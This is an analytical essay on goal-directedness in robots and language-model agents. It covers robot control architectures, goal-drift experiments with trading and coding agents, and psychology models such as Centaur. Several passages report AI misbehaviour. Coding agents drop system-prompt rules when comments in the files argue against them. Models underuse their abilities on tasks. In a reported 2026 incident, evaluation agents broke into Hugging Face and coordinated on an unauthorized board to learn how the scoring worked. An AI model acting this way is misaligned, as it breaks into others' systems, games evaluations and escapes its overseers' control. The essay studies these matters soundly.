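Figure's earlier Helix 02 has three levels, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The top level interprets language and plans the task. The middle level connects all the robot's sensors to all its joints and runs 200 times a second. The lowest level corrects balance and coordination 1,000 times a second, using feedback control as a thermostat does. In a demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher with 61 actions in four minutes, and closed a drawer with its hip. Figure did not publish an error rate or say how many attempts the film took. Google DeepMind also uses separate levels, with one model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, deciding what to do and another, Gemini Robotics 2, controlling the body, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to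 power robots of all shapes*.

Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 divides the work between two parts of a single system. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a language model with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is joined to an "action expert" with 860 million, which generates the movements. Physical Intelligence credits its training method more than this design for the results.

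A planner is useful only if it is fast enough and the controller follows its plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) found that the standard planner had to run a large model 57 times to produce one plan, and that the controller made too little use of the plan, probably because a controller can often predict the right movement from the camera image alone. If there is one cup on the table, it can learn to reach for cups without using the instruction. The researchers made the planner produce its plan in larger pieces, fed the plan into every layer of the controller, and trained the controller not to rely on shortcuts. Success on a standard set of long tasks rose from 91.0 to 96.2 per cent, so failures fell by more than half. On three tasks with a physical two-armed robot, however, success rates were about the same with each method.

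A robot may contain a readable statement of its subgoal and behave as that statement would suggest, even though the statement has little effect on its movements. This makes it hard to tell whether the robot acts for the sake of the goal. The devaluation experiments suggest a way to check. If someone changes the stated subgoal from the cup to the plate and leaves the scene as it was, a controller that uses the statement will reach for the plate.

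For long tasks, a robot also needs a record of what it has already done. Early planners such as SayCan chose from a list of skills that people had defined, combining a language model's suggestions with an estimate of what the robot could do in its situation. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses demonstrations to train a robot both to track its progress in words and to produce the movements. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a system that combines short-term and long-term memory so that robots can do tasks lasting more than ten minutes. That is long for a robot but much shorter than the student's evening of anatomy revision or her ten years of training.

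### Choosing when goals conflict

A robot with one assigned task has no final goals to choose among, so it chooses only how to carry out the task. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) describes a planner that handles routine decisions quickly and uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of its options when a decision would benefit from the prediction. Kool and colleagues proposed that people ration their planning in a similar way.

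Language-model agents face conflicts between goals, because instructions can come from several people and training also gives the models preferences. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) set up such conflicts in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They put a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work, and then asked for 12 pieces of code one after another. In one experiment, the rule was to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, while comments in the files warned that this was dangerous. In the reverse experiment, the rule forbade this and the comments gave reasons to do it. They ran each experiment ten times with each of three models.

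GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly broke the convenience rule as the work went on, but rarely broke the security rule. The largest effect came from a rule that told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. When comments argued against this rule, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request, while Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to it. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also dropped a rule that put usefulness above privacy, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 dropped the rule that protected privacy when comments argued that the data would be more useful without it.

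So an agent can have something like a standing goal that appears nowhere in its instructions, and this can outweigh the goal it was given. Calling all of this "drift" is a little unfair. A human engineer who refused to put passwords in the code after a colleague's warning would be showing good judgement, and GPT-5 mini had read many more warnings by the ninth request than by the first. But anyone who can edit the files can write such comments, true or false. The codebases were also small, and Saebo and colleagues tested only conflicts involving security or privacy, so the results are little guide to how agents would trade off, for example, speed against readable code.

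A more direct test put two people's instructions in conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell agents to maximize a hedge fund's profits, then had a user tell them to minimize its carbon emissions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 very rarely did. Those models failed by developers' standards, because developers intend system prompts to take priority. But this isn't obviously a failure to choose, since the agents were consistent about which instruction they followed.

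### Staying with an assigned goal

Machines can easily persist at a task when nothing diverts them. Market Business News reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over ten months, in about 1,250 hours of operation. Persistence is more interesting to study when something could draw an agent away from its goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, devised the standard test of whether language-model agents keep to a goal. An agent manages investments for a fictional firm and has a goal such as maximizing profit. At each step, representing three months of trading, it receives prices and can buy or sell. It also reads news articles and emails that favour the rival goal of cutting emissions, though none contains an instruction to switch. The researchers can infer which goal the agent is pursuing from its purchases instead of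 relying on what it writes about its intentions.

All four models tested, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the system prompt simply stated the goal of maximizing profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. With this wording and some extra supporting software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

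Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and a simpler score:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{assigned}} - B_{\text{rival}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $B_{\text{assigned}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal at step $t$, $B_{\text{rival}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the rival goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 70 million dollars in profitable stocks and 30 million in low-emission ones scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. If an agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Because the score depends on what the agent holds now, an agent that moves money into the wrong stocks can return to zero by moving it back.

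Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model scored zero for drift across all 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted. Evidence from 2024 therefore understates how well current agents stick to a goal under this kind of pressure.

The newer models did much worse when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, in which it drifted from its goal, then had another model continue from the same record for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted when working alone, continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which write out their reasoning before acting, usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

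In the commitment experiments, merely choosing a goal made people more likely to keep it. The results with language models suggest that some models instead rely heavily on the written record to work out what they are doing, so a record of another agent drifting from its goal can replace the goal in their instructions. Arike and colleagues had earlier found signs of the same mechanism when their agents became more likely to continue existing patterns as the record grew longer.

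Ambiguous instructions also explain some of the drift. When Menon and colleagues left out the instruction to use the entire budget, including stocks the agent already held, GPT-5 mini no longer recovered fully. It may have interpreted the task as investing new money well. An inherited record also had a different effect when the researchers repeated the test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while sicker patients died.

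### Effort and distraction

An agent can keep its goal and still not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. This separates an agent that could do better from one that is doing its best with limited ability. In simplified form, their measure is

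$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the result it would get by using its abilities fully. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with an imprecise ruler. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 centimetres on average, the model's towers average 16, and full use of its abilities would give 17. Its score is 1/2.

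To estimate the last of these figures, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to measure a block. They recorded its errors and used them to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Most models measured less carefully there, and all of them took fewer measurements. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could do.

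The tests date from March and April 2025 and mostly used models released in 2024, so the scores are now less useful than the method. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model trained this way would have reason to stop measuring early. The low scores could then reflect a compromise between the assigned goal, which is the only one the test measures, and the trained one.

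Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it tried to reach a goal square in grids with walls. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't relying on an accidental feature of the layout.

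They then put a locked door in the way and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, which shows that it can handle a subgoal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs.

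The model seems to have relied on a stored value that no longer applied. Keys are usually useful in games and stories, and the model presumably learned this from text, but the key had no use in this grid. When there was no door, the model made this error in 17 per cent of runs and ignored the key in most.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The map was imprecise, but the model's moves broadly agreed with it. After the model had reasoned in words, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. Realists about goals ask for this kind of internal evidence. But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the agreement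 between map and moves suggests, but does not prove, that the model uses the map.

### Changing course

Robots can revise a plan when something goes wrong. Figure reports that Helix 2.5 recovered from mistakes in the test homes without direct human help. When a robot drops its whole task, the decision usually comes from a person. Infobae's *Crean robots que piensan y actúan para ayudar a personas en hogares* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Chinese company Unitree in which a robot adjusting a hospital bed stopped at once when a user told it to. Responding to a new order mid-movement is valuable for safety, but it is quite different from giving up a goal of one's own, as a student does when she discovers she no longer wants to be a doctor.

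Menon and colleagues tested two kinds of goal revision in language-model agents. In the first, the system prompt told the agent to minimize emissions until the fund passed a threshold, and then to maximize profit. The agent had to notice for itself when this happened. The newer models consistently recognized the change, and most then followed the new goal closely, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

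The test became harder when a model took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the change. With the longer, 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. This was a mistake, because their instructions told them to use the whole budget.

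Arike and colleagues designed this kind of test to look for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI system begins to treat a means as a permanent end. Nobody has explained how a subgoal becomes a final goal in people, so it would be significant if this also happened in machines. These results are weak evidence that it does. A model that valued low emissions for their own sake would have bought more low-emission stocks, but these models stopped buying them and failed to sell the ones they already held.

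In the second test, the researchers let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited its system prompt to make the goal minimizing emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, but the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at switching. Because no message announced the change, the agent's record now showed 15 steps of disobedience to an instruction that seemed to have been there all along. Continuing to seek profit may therefore reflect confusion about what the instructions had been, so it would be a mistake to treat it as loyalty to a goal.

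In both tests, revising a goal meant adopting one that someone else had written. Neither test gave the agent a reason of its own to conclude that profit or low emissions were not worth pursuing.

### Subgoals nobody requested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that several hundred of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less by stealing the answers.

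Nobody had asked the agents to carry out this attack. It is strong evidence that agents can form ambitious subgoals that their developers neither wrote down nor wanted, and can pursue them together. Whether it shows a new final goal depends on why the agents wanted to understand the scoring. The simplest explanation is that they broke in to learn how the scoring worked so that they could score well. Scoring well was close to the task they were given, so on this explanation breaking in and understanding the scoring were both subgoals.

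A second explanation is that training gave the agents a general tendency to seek high scores, whether or not this served the purpose of the task. That would be a final goal different from the one their developers intended. The agents would still have acquired it in training, much as GPT-5 mini acquired its preference for security, and not during the evaluation. A third possibility is that they had come to value information about the scoring for its own sake.

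All three explanations predict the attack, so the attack alone can't distinguish them, but devaluation could help. If researchers convinced similar agents that nobody would record or use their scores, agents that wanted information about the scoring only as a means would lose interest in it, while agents that valued the information for itself would keep investigating.

### Seven capacities and the order of evolution

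Chai and Railton's seven capacities are one way to compare these systems with animals and people. They treat each capacity as a matter of degree. They count even a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, since it maps a room and responds to dust, though it ranks low on these capacities.

| Capacity | Example from current systems | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the situation and the available actions | the rough map that Arghal and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B | the map is imprecise |
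| Goal-directedness, or having goals and using resources for them | 30 steps without drift in Menon and colleagues' test | another agent's record can displace the goal |
| Expectation, or assigning values to possible actions | *$\tau_0$-VLA*'s predictions of consequences | it makes them only for some decisions |
| Decision-making | a coding agent's choice between a rule and a trained preference | comments in a file can change it |
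| Planning and self-monitoring | Helix 02's 61 actions in a row | controllers can neglect their plans |
| Learning from unexpected results | a Physical Intelligence model that improves through practice | Figure kept Helix 2.5 fixed during its home tests |
| Autonomy, or doing all this without outside control | Helix 2.5's recovery from mistakes | people assign the tasks |

Current systems have every capacity on Chai and Railton's list to some degree. But Chai and Railton define goal-directedness as the capacity to "have or acquire" goals, so a machine can score well on it with a goal someone else gave it. The list is a better measure of how well a system pursues goals than of where they come from. Robots also lag behind digital systems. Chai and Railton judge that robots remain largely in research and early deployment, and Market Business News reports that buyers of 1X's household robot,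 NEO, can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar tasks.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, proposes that AI researchers could learn from how biological agents evolved. On the evolutionary line to humans, animals had a series of distinct, increasingly complex architectures for agency. Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. Developers of language models reverse this order by starting with language and adding action and feedback later, so one could object that the models lack the architecture that humans already had when they began to use language. One way to test this objection is to check whether the models meet Tomasello's standard for a psychological agent, which requires a feedback loop, informed choices and monitoring.

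A language model that only continues a text has no such loop, but an agent built around one usually does, because its software makes it plan, act, observe the result and try again. Helix 02 has a much faster loop for controlling its body. The objection is therefore right about language models alone, but not about everything engineers build with them.

It has more force against the connection between monitoring and control. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it needed more measurements but didn't take them. Several models in the trading test named the right goal but left the wrong stocks in place. A cat that notices its prey has moved doesn't usually pounce on the old spot. These models can describe a goal correctly without acting on it, as one might expect if engineers had added control to a system built to produce descriptions. But GPT-5.1, another language model, recovered consistently in the same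 trading test, so better training may reduce the fault without a new architecture.

The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to Tomasello's last stage because the agents coordinated their work through written messages. They may have had a joint goal and held each other to it, or each may have only used information that the others posted. We can't tell which from the number of agents and messages. One test would be whether an agent kept helping the others after it had what it needed.

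In animals, the older systems that regulate the body supply goals as well as carrying them out. Hunger, for example, both starts and ends the search for food. The engineered layers only carry goals out. The lower levels of Helix 02 keep the robot balanced and move its hands, but a person has to give it the goal of emptying a dishwasher.

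## Whether building such agents requires understanding people

The barrier argument's second premise is that engineers cannot supply an operation that nobody can specify. *Argumentation*, a paper on human-centred AI, makes a related assumption when it calls understanding human intelligence the main challenge for AI in general. But shepherds bred herding dogs without knowing what happens in a dog's brain. They kept the pups of the dogs that herded well, which they could do because they could recognize good herding.

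### Predicting, explaining and specifying

"Understanding" how people handle goals could mean being able to predict what they do, explain it, or specify it. A flatmate who knows that a student revises every evening can predict what she will do tonight. To explain it, the flatmate would have to know what makes her revise, which could be an intention, a habit or fear of the exam. To specify it, someone would have to write instructions that an engineer could use to build a machine that does the same.

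Explaining, predicting and specifying something take different kinds of understanding, and a person can have one without the others. Physicists can explain how the Sun fuses hydrogen, but nobody has built a power station that runs on fusion. The premise that building agents with their own goals requires understanding people is about specifying human decision-making, while most of the evidence that we don't understand it is about explaining it. Recent work in psychology shows how well people's decisions can be predicted without being able to explain or specify how they make them.

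### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They gathered 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session in ordinary English. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the text before it. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and adjusted only newly added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total. Training took about five days on one processor.

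Binz and colleagues held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, and averaged the scores. A lower average means better predictions. An average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64 per cent. The table converts all the scores this way.

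| Test | Centaur | Specialist psychological model | Llama without the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| Two-step task with a new cover story | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Gambling task with three options | 66% | 38% | 54% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | none available | 15% |

On familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one case. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The three-option task extended a two-option task from the training data. That data also included tasks with more than three options, but none with exactly three. The logic result is less impressive than it looks, because the problems were based on the American law school admission test, whose questions normally have five possible answers. If these did too, a model that gave each answer a 20 per cent probability would have scored slightly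 better than Centaur.

Still, Centaur has a remarkable range for one model, and it can help explain people's choices. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two strategies, counting good ratings and following the best expert, fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand.

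The researchers used Centaur to find where their explanation was wrong, but they had to come up with the better one themselves. They describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

### What the critics found

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody put Centaur through severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of human thinking, and that even a perfect match to human behavior wouldn't explain anything. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports critics' complaints that Centaur recalls more digits and responds faster than people can.

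Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that a real theory of the mind excludes some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. They expect that Centaur could learn to predict such data as readily as human data. If so, its success in predicting human data doesn't reveal which mechanism people have. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which describe and predict, and explanatory models, which also capture the mechanism.

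Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur understands the experiments at all or only picks up patterns in people's answers. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur largely ignored the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks tested, though less well than with the real instructions. This is weak evidence that it misunderstands tasks, because the text still described every trial, including people choosing other letters, and a sensible reader asked to predict those choices would have ignored the order too. But when Liu and Ding removed everything except the choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialist models on two of the four tasks, which is harder to explain if its predictions depend on understanding the task.

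Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. When they hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned. Choice patterns alone therefore can't account for most of these models' success. Oh and Gobet nevertheless see such models as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory still has to explain, rather than as theories of cognition themselves.

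### Predicting a person and acting like one

If a model could predict every choice a person would make in every situation, an engineer could build an agent that behaves like a person by having the model act on its predictions. Sufficiently accurate prediction would then be enough, without an explanation of how people decide. But a model can score well on prediction and still behave quite differently from a person when it runs on its own.

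Suppose someone presses the left button 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and presses the right button 50 times. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But an agent that started on the left and followed this rule would press left forever, even after the button stopped paying.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this fault in Centaur. They let it play a game in which one option paid off 80 per cent of the time for 50 trials and then swapped odds with the other. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted people's choices less well but switched more convincingly. In another game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they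 have one, but Centaur didn't.

Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur matched people on that game. They compared total winnings and a measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better option as the game went on. Both results could be correct, but if so, matching people's average winnings is a rather easy test.

For the barrier argument, Centaur has a more basic limitation. It predicts how people pursue a goal that an experimenter has given them. For example, the part of the magic-carpet test reproduced in a University of Edinburgh lecture handout includes the sentence "Your goal is to get as many coins as possible". Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, argue that Centaur's own task is always to finish a story about somebody in an experiment.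 An engineer could not learn from any of this how a person comes to want to be a doctor. A model trained on thousands of people's diaries might predict that better, but as far as anyone knows, it could have the same trouble as Centaur when it had to act.

### Building without a theory

Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the premise that agents with their own goals can't be built without a specification. Through variation and selection, it produced animals that form goals and people who choose careers, without any theory of how to do so. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that engineers don't have hundreds of millions of years. A specification might therefore save them time, but evolution shows that it isn't strictly necessary.

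Engineers also deliberately build systems they don't fully understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Engineers understand those lines well, but the trained network contains millions of numbers, and nobody can usefully explain how it uses them to tell a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough never to lose, with Go, where nobody has found a short set of rules for playing well. If a skill has no short description, engineers who waited for one before building a system with that skill would never build it.

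Some researchers suspect that it will be easier to understand how a brain learns than what it has learned. If so, an account of human goals might never be a readable list of steps. An engineer could still build an agent with its own goals by specifying the right way for it to learn.

Richard Sutton, who helped to develop options, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly built in what they thought they knew about how people do these things. Their programs improved for a while, then lost to general methods, mainly search and learning, that could use more computing power. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes the same change in work on language. Researchers used to design separate solutions to narrow problems, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. The best systems now start from a model trained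 on a huge range of text and add a little training for each task.

These examples are enough to reject the premise as stated. Engineers can build a system that performs an operation they can't specify, as long as they can specify a process that produces that operation.

### What should the training reward?

All of Sutton's examples have a measure of success, which goal formation lacks. A program learning Go receives the result of each game, and a speech recognizer's output can be compared with a correct transcript. The shepherd, too, could see which dog brought in the sheep. A process that learns to form goals would need a comparable measure, and it isn't clear what that should be.

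A machine rewarded for people's approval would learn to guess what they want. One rewarded for learning progress could drop plates just to learn what happens, and one rewarded for keeping itself running would have a reason to protect only its power supply. Engineers could also train a machine to copy the goals that people describe in writing, but it would learn the goals people say they have, which may not be the ones they actually have.

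Each of these signals would produce goals of some kind, but none distinguishes a goal worth having from one that merely scores well. A parent can sometimes tell that a teenager has chosen badly, but parents disagree, and the result may not be clear for twenty years, when it is too late to correct much.

Evolution selected for reproduction, a simple signal, yet it produced people who use contraception. Engineers who copied this method might well get an agent with its own goals, but they would have little reason to expect those goals to be the ones they intended.

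### Lake and his commentators

In their 2017 paper "Building machines that learn and think like people", Brenden Lake and colleagues listed what machine learning still lacked, including causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds, and the ability to learn how to learn. One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Someone who knows the game can immediately switch to trying for the lowest score, but the programs of the time would have had to train again because everything they had learned was tied to one reward.

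Several commentators thought the list left out too much about motivation. Dominik Güss and Dietrich Dörner replied that a theory of human intelligence has to include motives and emotions. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer pointed to curiosity and the ability to choose one's own goals, which researchers in other parts of AI were already studying. Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues at DeepMind agreed with most of the list but wanted agents to build their own models of the world with as little help from human designers as possible.

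Language-model agents and some newer robots can now take on a new goal from a sentence, with no further training, so the complaint about Frostbite no longer holds for machines in general. MAGELLAN combines a language model with the kind of curiosity that Oudeyer described. These systems gained their abilities mostly through Botvinick's approach of learning on a large scale, without a settled theory of human motivation. But their motives still come from the people who use or design them.

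### Knowing what one has built

Suppose engineers train the hospital robot on 10,000 cases, all with correct records, and reward it whenever a patient's record is marked "recovered". The result could be a robot that pursues recovery or one that pursues records marked "recovered". Both behave the same way throughout training, so an engineer could predict every action correctly and still not know which robot she has until somebody makes a mistake in a record.

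This suggests a weaker thesis than the barrier argument's. Engineers may not need much understanding to build an agent with its own goals, but they do need it to know which goals the agent has and when it will change them. For that they have to understand the machine, whereas the barrier argument is about understanding people.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have a limited understanding of how these models reach their solutions, and that attempts to read their internal mechanisms have so far given partial explanations of fairly simple processes. Knowing how a network was trained isn't enough to explain its solution either. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes the link from a network's task, design and training method to the solution it finds as "typically not rigorous". By contrast, Rao and Georgeff could predict exactly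 when their air-traffic agent would abandon a landing order, because they had written the rule.

Testing behaviour helps, but mostly in situations like the ones tested. For example, the scores of eight of Oh and Gobet's models differed by at most 0.028 on familiar experiments but by up to 0.244 on eighteen new ones. These models predict people and don't pursue goals, but the hospital robots raise the same difficulty, because systems that have behaved alike so far can behave differently later.

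People often have good reason to trust each other, and their dogs, without knowing how brains work. But a person judging another person can draw on a lifetime's experience of creatures much like herself, and a trained machine may not be much like her. An engineer can also run a devaluation test without looking inside the robot, for example by deliberately entering a false record and seeing whether the robot keeps treating the patient. However, the test works only because she thought of that particular confusion. How much understanding she needs depends on how much harm the machine could do if she has guessed its goals wrongly, so the weaker thesis shouldn't require a full explanation of a machine before anyone may trust it.

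The science of human goals is modestly useful here. Engineers can use its devaluation test and its distinction between final goals and subgoals to work out what to look for in a machine, even though the machine may work quite differently from a person.

### Are people the right model?

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a machine that matches human performance needn't explain it, just as aeroplanes fly but not the way birds do. They found that language models with no special training on the two-step task came close to Centaur's fit once they had a description of how the task worked. The comparison is encouraging for people who want to build agents, though, because the Wright brothers didn't need to explain how birds fly to build an aeroplane.

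Engineers would probably leave out much of what this research has found about human goals. Few people would want a robot that procrastinates, or one that continues a nearly finished job because it hasn't detected that the job has become hopeless. Other features probably belong to any agent with limited time to think. The Tileworld robots, for example, did better with some commitment to their plans, though they weren't designed to resemble people.

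Luc Beaudoin, who designed the robot nursemaid with Aaron Sloman, uses Sloman's idea of a "space of possible minds" in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*. On this view, human minds occupy one region of a large space, and there may be many ways to build an agent that generates its own top-level goals. Beaudoin treats that ability as a major dividing line, and thinks an agent that only derives subgoals from somebody else's task, however cleverly, lacks it. If he is right, a theory of people would describe only one of the ways to build an agent with its own goals.

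*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* claims a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required would grow far beyond anything practical. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't support the barrier argument, which holds that the obstacle is a lack of understanding. The proof also doesn't rule out simpler agents with their own goals. A cat has goals that nobody assigned to it, though its cognition is far below human level.

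People are still the standard for judging whether such agents succeed. They are the only known agents that choose careers, regret them and come to care about something new, so "general goal-directed behaviour" mostly means behaviour like theirs. But we can recognize what people do well without knowing how they do it, as a shepherd can with his dogs, and that is enough to use them as a standard.

### The version that survives

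The second premise fails because a trained or evolved system can have abilities that nobody specified. It can be replaced with the claim that, to build an operation deliberately, engineers need either a mechanism they can write down or a way to recognize success, so that they can select or train for it.

For much of what an agent with its own goals needs, engineers have either an accepted mechanism to program or an accepted score to train against. They can write rules for choosing among goals and staying with them, and they can train a machine to connect a goal to its next movement. But they have neither a mechanism nor a score for forming final goals that are worth having, or for revising those goals for the better. Strong performance on other tasks can't substitute for a score, since *Six misconceptions about large language models* warns against treating broad ability at tasks as evidence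 of agency.

So the surviving argument's conclusion is that nobody can yet set out to build an agent that forms and revises its own final goals well, and know that they have succeeded. The argument doesn't rule out an agent with its own final goals emerging from training meant for something else, and it gives no reason to think the developers would notice.
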